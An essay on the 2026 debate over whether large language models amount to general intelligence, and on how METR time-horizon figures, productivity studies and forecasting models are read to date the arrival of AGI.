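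Models also hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. The authors say that this is becoming less common and that humans have false memories and biases too. Several commenters thought the two kinds of error were too different to compare. One said that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which questions they are likely to get wrong, while a model's errors are unpredictable.

Finally, a model needs vastly more data than a child does to learn a language. The authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a year. This is convincing for a skill someone already has, but less so if general intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, as ARC Prize believes, because slow learning is then the deficiency at issue.

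### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

*Nature* later published a short response by the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural researcher Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. They published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in Marcus's newsletter. The title of their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, fairly sums up their view.

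They argue first that success on benchmarks is weak evidence of competence in unfamiliar conditions. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill and removes the complications of real life. Companies also have strong financial reasons to train models on the tests or on similar material. In medical studies they cite, models stayed accurate even without key information, which suggests that they weren't using it, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly.

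They also cite economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence about the models than they imply, because AI can be slow to spread through the economy whichever side is right.

Their other main argument is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In 2025, Quattrociocchi and several colleagues asked humans and language models to judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident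 answer, even when the uncertainty was stated explicitly in the input.

This is the best evidence in the reply because it doesn't depend on a theory of what happens inside a model. The difference in process led to a difference in behaviour, which the researchers found by looking at hard cases instead of average agreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap between what models say in text and what they do as agents. It also notes that models can pass tests of whether they grasp another person's false belief, yet small changes can cause them to make mistakes.

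Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also accuse Chen and his co-authors of redefining AGI. They say the term long had a stable meaning, centred on robust and flexible competence, which recent writers have weakened. This is doubtful, since a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence from the technical literature. Even if they were right about the word's history, it would have no bearing on what the models can do.

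### Does it matter how a model gets its answers?

Edward Feser, a philosopher who rejects the *Nature* article's conclusion, separates two easily confused questions in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He treats what intelligence is as a metaphysical question and how we could tell that something has it as an epistemological one. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made an objection of each kind.

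Maudlin's best-known objection is that intelligence can't simply be a matter of producing the right outputs. An enormous look-up table that listed a suitable response to every possible input could, in principle, handle any task that people do by typing. But nobody would call the table intelligent, because the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who wrote it.

This is a good objection to a definition that mentions only outputs, but a weaker one to an argument that treats outputs as evidence. Such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so when a real machine answers well, we can rule out that it is using one. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant to his conceptual point. He adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs at a practical size, but that assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question under discussion.

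His other objection, about evidence, is harder to answer. We credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they have human brains and are working unaided, so they are probably doing something similar to what we do. Using that information isn't a bias. Maudlin compares it to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing fakes.

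In *AI and the human mind*, an April letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a related argument. The comment article treats a person and a model as black boxes and judges both by their outputs, but Vannacci thinks only the person is a black box. Nobody fully understands how a brain produces thought, so intelligence is the best available explanation for what people do. Engineers, however, built the models and know their operating principle, the statistical prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci considers this enough to explain a model's behaviour. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the system does. In a longer Italian version, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci says such proof is possible in principle but nobody has provided it.

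An inference to the best explanation depends on the rival explanations, and a model's performance has some that a person's doesn't. If a model passes the bar exam, we should consider whether it memorised millions of similar answers, a possibility we don't usually consider with a student.

However, Vannacci's standard seems impossible to meet. Any machine's behaviour follows from its mechanism, so no machine could pass, however clever it was. The standard also implies, oddly, that if neuroscientists completely explained the brain, we would lose our reason for calling each other intelligent.

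"Predicting the next token" describes what a model outputs and much of how engineers trained it, but it doesn't explain how the network works out which token should come next. Bergen told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account" of how the models' abilities emerged. A commenter on Leiter Reports pointed out that developers now also train models by letting them attempt many problems and rewarding correct solutions, which is more than copying patterns in text.

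Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, makes a more practical objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Salvaggio argues that engineers optimise LLMs to produce the outward signs of thought, so using those signs as evidence of thought is circular. This is a serious problem for the Turing test, since a chatbot's makers want it to sound human. It is much less of a problem when the output can be checked without relying on human impressions. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, because code either runs or it doesn't. The same is true of mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

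### What is left without the word "intelligence"

Suppose we now apply Chalmers's test and ban "intelligence", along with close relatives such as "AGI", "understanding" and "thought". A surprising amount of the exchange disappears, because the two sides accept many of the same facts. Both agree, for instance, that the models of early 2026 didn't set their own goals. They only disagreed about whether that disqualifies them. But each of the five objections also has a version that doesn't need the banned words:

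| Objection | Common ground | Disagreement that survives the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Models wait for a person to set a task | Can they cope when nobody has specified the task? |
| Embodiment | A chatbot has no body | Does this limit what it can learn to do? |
| World models | Models can answer many "what if" questions | Do the answers stay correct in unfamiliar physical situations? |
| Hallucination | Models and people both make confident mistakes | Can anyone predict a model's mistakes as well as an expert's? |
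| Learning efficiency | Models need far more data than a child | Can they learn a skill for which there is little data? |

All the questions in the last column are factual, and most concern how models perform on unfamiliar tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly asks whether the next frontier models will reason robustly about cases unlike their training data, about cause and effect, and through long problems with many steps.

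The ban also helps with smaller disputes. On Leiter Reports, the philosopher Brian Leiter wrote that law professors find LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Models learn from written opinions, which often omit the judges' real reasons. Another commenter replied that this makes the models ignorant, not unintelligent. Without the banned word, the only question left is whether a model can predict what a court will do, and researchers can test that.

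Some sceptics make much stronger factual claims. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of systems AGI would require. If that is right, people should be able to do some things that no machine ever will, whatever we call those abilities.

#### Factual claims that later results have overtaken

Several of the sceptics' claims from early 2026 were out of date by the end of the year. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote that LLMs "struggle with long-horizon reasoning". By November, the evaluator METR was reporting that public models succeeded half the time on some tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours.

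They also played down the first AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They wrote that the proofs mostly came from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not deep. That was reasonable for the Erdős problems, but the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped prove that November, is not obscure. A sceptic could still argue that the proof recombines known ideas, but mathematicians had failed to find that combination since 1859. The proof also refutes the commenter on Leiter Reports who saw "no evidence" that LLMs could produce original proofs and no reason to expect any. It belongs in the *Nature* article's third tier, at least as a joint achievement of a model and a mathematician.

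Another commenter, Franz-Peter Griesmaier, saw ample room for models to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, because they had scored between 2% and 14%. Those scores were already old when he quoted them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools.

The claim that models generalize poorly to new situations is only partly out of date. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can handle some kinds of novelty well, though perhaps not open-ended tasks. Models depend on people less than they used to, but Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann proof, and models generally still start from a goal that someone else gives them. The news-source experiment tested models that are now obsolete, so someone would have to repeat it to learn whether today's models are still overconfident.

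#### Disagreement about evidence

Only part of the argument about mechanism remains under the ban. Everyone agrees that Maudlin's table would give good answers and that it would do so by looking them up. Without the word "intelligent", it is hard to say what is left to disagree about. Maudlin might invoke Chalmers's exception and say that understanding is a basic concept that no other words can express. People who think that understanding requires consciousness may have something like this in mind. If so, their disagreement with Chen is real, but no performance test will resolve it.

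A disagreement about method remains. Suppose a model and a person get the same score on a hard exam. To predict whether they will do equally well on a new problem, Chen and his co-authors would rely mainly on the range and difficulty of what each has already done. Maudlin and Quattrociocchi would also want to know how each arrived at the answers, because a process unlike ours may fail where ours doesn't.

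The sceptics are right that mechanism is relevant. Someone who knows that an apple is made of wax can predict what will happen when they bite into it. But to be useful as evidence, a theory about mechanism has to predict where the failures will occur. The theory that a model "only predicts the next token" didn't predict that models would be overconfident about news sources yet able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. As models do well on more tasks that they can't have memorised, this kind of argument needs more support.

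#### What the label is for

The remaining question is what we should call "general intelligence", and both sides have practical reasons to care. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus worry that institutions will give AI systems too much trust and authority if they overestimate how well the systems think. Salvaggio fears that the public will hear "AGI" and imagine a machine that knows what it knows. Chen and his co-authors worry that people will refuse to face a major change because it threatens their sense of being special. They compare this change to learning from Copernicus that the Earth isn't the centre of the cosmos. Money can also be at stake, as a commenter on Leiter Reports noted, because OpenAI had contract clauses that AGI would trigger.

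This looks like the cooks' argument over the chili, in that each side wants the word used in a way that will lead people to act sensibly. One could also refuse to choose. The philosophical reply *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and answers the *Nature* article's question with yes in one sense and no in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to remain superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, in combinations we don't see in people. If they are right, any single label for AI's abilities will mislead some people.

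However, agreeing on a word wouldn't settle what to do. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. A hospital deciding whether to let a model read scans without a doctor needs to know how often the model makes mistakes, whether anyone can tell when mistakes are likely, and who is responsible for them. Chen and Marcus could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether the model is intelligent.

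## Why the same capability results are read in opposite ways

Believers and sceptics often draw opposite conclusions from test results they both accept. The best-known case is a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has published a chart of time horizons since 2025. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people post the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls such charts badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

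### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model works for 27 hours. The hours are human ones, and METR ignores how long the model takes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for the 228 software tasks that METR was using in early 2026:

1. METR writes instructions for each task and a program that decides whether a solution is correct. The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a small AI system.
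2. Several software engineers attempt the task against the clock, typically making about four attempts between them. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, and the result is the task's "human time".
3. Each AI model gets the same instructions and attempts the task several times without help. METR records whether each attempt succeeded.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, giving the model's chance of success at each human time.

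METR's original curve has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly its success rate drops each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. At that point the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. The 80% horizon is the shorter t at which p is 80%. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes.

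The 50% is an average success rate over many tasks of similar length. A model could reach it by having an even chance on every task, or by always solving half of them and never solving the rest. Trying again would help a user only in the first case.

### The November 2026 update

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

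The update also covers work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of such work. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

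One likely reason for the gap is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for correct solutions, which is easy when a computer can check the answer. It is much harder when the task is choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

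Someone who thinks human-level AI is close will see a steep trend and expect judgment to improve too, while a capability sceptic will conclude that the trend applies only to tasks a computer can mark. The results are clear evidence of rapid progress on those tasks. They also show judgment improving from a low level, but nobody has measured it well enough to say how fast.

### How precise the numbers are

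It is hard to find people to spend days on a test. The task set that METR enlarged in January 2026 included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times across all 228 tasks came from an expert's judgment.

The best models soon solved most of the tasks, which made their horizons harder to estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR, where she works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The longer tasks in the November update should help, although many of their human times are also estimates.

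The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. The January change raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The rate of growth is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with difficulty would change the growth rate, however. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers,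 those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Even an accurate growth rate can be hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but they found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

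### From 27 hours to 23 minutes

Few employers would keep someone who failed half the time, so it is natural to ask how long a task can be if the model has to succeed more often. Suppose that failure is equally likely in every hour of work, an assumption examined in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Success then declines in the way a radioactive substance decays, halving every 27 hours:

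p = 0.5^(t/27), or equivalently t = 27 × log₂(1/p)

At 80% success, t is 27 × 0.322, or about 8.7 hours. At 99%, it is 27 × 0.0145, or about 23 minutes. People who believe AI is near human level tend to quote the 27 hours, while those who doubt that it is ready for serious work care more about the 23 minutes.

The calculation is only an illustration, and METR's measured 80% horizons don't follow it closely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. The formula predicts 18 minutes at 80%. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%, so GPT-5 was much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

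Another way to do the calculation is to use METR's own curve. The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons determines β, which determines the rest of the curve. The table shows the results a model with a 27-hour horizon would have if its β were the same as each of these older models'.

| Required success rate | Constant failure | METR's curve, β from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR's curve, β from GPT-5 |
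|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 9.8 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 5.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 57 minutes | 6 minutes |

The bottom row varies almost tenfold depending on the assumption, so the 23 minutes isn't reliable as a measurement. METR's tasks couldn't provide a good measurement anyway, because faulty scoring programs in a handful of the few hundred tasks would keep even a perfect model below 99%.

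Which row matters depends on how much work it takes to check the answer. If a computer can verify it, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because the user can discard the failures and run it again. If checking takes an expert as long as doing the work, or if a mistake can't be undone, even a 99% success rate may be too low.

### The Riemann hypothesis and ordinary work

Results are easiest to check in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November, the same day as METR's update. It was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

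In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) says the proof may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. He cites it and METR's trend as reasons to take predictions of imminent superintelligence seriously, though he doesn't share those predictions. He favours what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that AI is improving rapidly but doubts that it will transform the world within a few years.

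Current models still fail at more mundane work. Also in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

The failures sceptics used to share, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", were of a different kind and came from models that are now obsolete. Walsh's remark about trivial tasks that GPT-6 Astra can't do was a prediction, not a documented failure. The better-documented weaknesses of recent models are in professional work that calls for judgment.

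Believers and sceptics may read the same results in opposite ways because both expect an AI's abilities to go together, as human abilities tend to. Someone who could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably also learn to do a research assistant's job. A believer who reasons about AI in this way might conclude from the proof that the office failures are a minor problem that will soon disappear, while a sceptic might conclude from the failures that the proof must be less impressive than it looks. Neither conclusion follows, because the proof is correct however badly the same model does office work, and a single success, reached with an expert's guidance, doesn't show how often the model would succeed at other tasks.

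### What the Fields medallists objected to

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. Scientific American reported the declaration under the headline *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). A reader who saw only the headline might expect the medallists to call AI's mathematical ability hype.

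*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Terence Tao signed and posted on his blog (Tao, 2026), begins by accepting that LLMs "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". The signatories object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving a famous problem has been valuable mainly for the new ideas it required, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. Companies often rush to announce AI solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The signatories fear that a flood of "true/false" results will damage how people come to understand mathematics and train students.

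Tao therefore sides with neither AI enthusiasts nor mathematicians who want to keep AI out. The declaration says AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it. Mathematicians also disagree with one another. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, explained publicly why he hadn't signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He thinks groups of mathematicians can learn to interpret AI proofs too.

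A believer can fairly cite the declaration as expert testimony that the ability is real, since the signatories had strong reasons to play it down. A sceptic can cite it for the narrower point that the number of problems solved is a poor measure of how much anyone has understood, but it does not support the view that AI's results in mathematics are overrated.

### What happens inside AI companies

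AI companies use their own models heavily, so their records are useful for comparing benchmark results with actual work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI published data in November showing that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. Naam used this and similar data from Google to argue that the famous METR charts are wrong. He estimates that, at 80% success, the time horizons projected from METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. The projection for September's best models was 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. This implies that OpenAI's figure is only about 12 minutes.

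Part of the gap comes from Naam's method. He estimated the horizons from a different index instead of using METR's own measurements. His 26.7 hours is the horizon at 80% success, whereas METR's figure two months later, up to 27 hours, is for 50% success. Under the constant-failure formula, 27 hours at 50% becomes 8.7 hours at 80%, which is still more than forty times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Naam also responds to critics who point out that employees can ask for things no one could do with the information given. If more than a fifth of requests are like that, no model can reach 80% success at any task length, and a low internal horizon would partly reflect the requests. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but nobody filters office requests that way.

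An assessment of Anthropic that METR published in early November supports the other side. According to Williams, METR found that the company's models had improved on benchmarks almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the current speed-up. Anthropic required METR to redact much of the evidence, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company making such claims.

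Believers infer from the Anthropic assessment that AI is already doing serious research work, and sceptics infer from OpenAI's data that AI can't be trusted with real tasks for more than a few minutes. Both could be true, because a tool that often fails can still save experts a lot of time if they check its output and restart it. But OpenAI's data are evidence against assuming that a company can hand over a 27-hour project to an AI with a 27-hour benchmark horizon.

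### Do people work faster with AI?

METR itself produced the best-known evidence that AI can disappoint in practice. In a trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

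The trial shows that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, which is a reason to distrust surveys that rely on their estimates. It also shows that benchmark scores don't translate directly into saved time, since the models then in use could complete many hour-long tasks in METR's tests. Sceptics often cite the trial as proof that AI's usefulness is an illusion, but those models are long obsolete and the programmers knew their projects unusually well, so the 19% slowdown can't be applied to current models or to all programmers.

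METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Programmers from the first trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, although both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. The experiment had also become hard to run because many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. This probably made the measured benefit too small, and METR decided to redesign the study. A believer can reasonably infer that the tools had improved, but the follow-up can't show by how much.

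Effects on whole firms have been smaller. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported that it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

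Sceptics say that if AI were as good as people claim, a technology this widespread would show up in the results. Believers reply that firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and that the survey mostly reflects the use of much weaker models. The survey supports only the claim that the average effect had been small so far. Executives who used AI did so sparingly, which fits the believers' explanation, but sceptics could answer that people use a tool sparingly when it isn't much help. Executives may also misjudge AI's effect on a company, since the programmers in METR's study misjudged its effect on their own work.

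### The missing white-collar jobs

If AI can do office work, it may eventually reduce the number of office jobs. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, the gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

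Believers see the first sign of AI replacing skilled workers. The pattern fits this reading, since a firm that needs fewer people can stop replacing those who leave. Sceptics point to other explanations, such as higher interest rates and over-hiring after the pandemic. The timing supports the sceptics for the early part of the decline, because the best public model in April 2023 was GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes and couldn't have replaced many office workers. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020.

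The figures support the claim that white-collar hiring has been unusually weak, but they don't identify the cause. Even if AI is the cause, the figures don't prove that it can do the missing jobs. Managers might stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, and employment would then fall whether or not they are right.

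## How a view of present AI becomes a forecast date

To turn a view of what today's models can do into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to choose a milestone, find a trend that leads towards it, decide whether the trend will speed up or meet obstacles, and allow time for people to put the technology to use. Two people who accept the same test results can make different choices at any of these steps and end up decades apart.

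The choice of milestone alone can shift a forecast date by years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people might mean when they talk about timelines, including the completion of a system with particular abilities, its first effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

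### Extrapolating the time horizon

The simplest way to get a date is to assume that time horizons, which METR measures in skilled-human working time, will keep doubling at a fixed pace. The wait is then:

t = D × log₂(H/h)

- h is today's time horizon.
- H is the horizon that the forecaster thinks the milestone requires.
- D is the time each doubling takes.
- log₂(H/h) is the number of doublings needed to get from h to H.

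If the target is 2,000 hours, roughly what a full-time employee works in a year, the horizon has to grow 74-fold from 27 hours, which takes 6.2 doublings. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, it will reach the target in about 22 months, in autumn 2028. If it doubles every seven months, METR's older estimate for the period since 2019, it will take about 44 months, until mid-2030.

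One argument for the slower pace is that companies can rapidly increase the computing power they use for reinforcement learning only while it is a small share of their computing budgets. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that share becomes sizeable. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

The other inputs matter as much as D. In this table, each row changes one assumption and counts from November 2026:

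| Assumption changed | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| None (27 hours now, 3.6 months per doubling) | 22 |
| Seven months per doubling | 44 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 17 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before | 29 |
| Today's horizon is really 540 hours | 7 |
| Today's horizon is really 9 hours | 28 |

The last two rows reflect the kind of work a forecaster has in mind. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons were around 20 times longer on software tasks with cheap, easy checks than on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If those ratios still hold, a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to 540 hours on the first kind of work and as little as 9 on the second. The OpenAI data that Naam used imply a much larger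 gap, with a horizon of 12 minutes at 80% success. From that starting point, a 2,000-hour horizon is four years away even at the fast pace.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the row with shrinking doublings, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, so the horizon would pass any length within three years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will curve upwards in this way, and that the curve a forecaster assumes can produce vastly different predictions.

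They also doubt that anyone knows the right H, because it is unclear what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or "whether any finite value would". A model might finish year-long projects with checkable results and still be unable to choose which projects are worth a year. The formula also uses the 50% horizon. If failure is equally likely in every hour of work, a forecaster who wants 80% success has to add about six months to the forecast date. Finally, a constant D assumes that spending on chips and researchers will keep growing as it has, and that AI won't change the speed of its own development.

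### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit that published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs it, and Eli Lifland is one of its main forecasters. Their model drops the assumption that D is constant.

It tracks "effective compute", which is the amount of computation that goes into training a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Twice as many chips double it, and so does a training method that needs half as much computation for the same result. The forecast then goes through these stages:

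1. AI helps programmers, so researchers can run their experiments sooner and software efficiency improves faster.
2. AI becomes Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
3. AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. It becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
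4. These AI researchers build a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Whether progress accelerates along the way depends on a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. A weak link anywhere slows the whole loop. Sceptics usually doubt the second link, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and a laboratory gains little from having ten times as many ideas if it can only test as many as before.

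The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026 Lifland and his colleagues came to prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The method is similar to the earlier one, but the target is easier to interpret.

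Kokotajlo and Lifland publish revisions to their forecasts. Most of the dates below are medians, meaning they thought the milestone was as likely to come before the date as after it. The 2025 figures for strong AGI come from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement they wrote with two of their critics.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
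| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The dates moved later during 2025, because of events and changes to the forecasters' model, then earlier in 2026. The jump in the last row is larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Since August 2026, the forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

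Some of the movement came from new data, such as METR's faster trend, and some from a change of judgment. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the simple formula, with his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, perhaps a third of his revision. Someone less impressed by the model could accept every measurement and still keep a later date.

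### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision followed the first detailed outside look at whether AI was speeding up AI research, which METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks ending in late October 2026, a few METR staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

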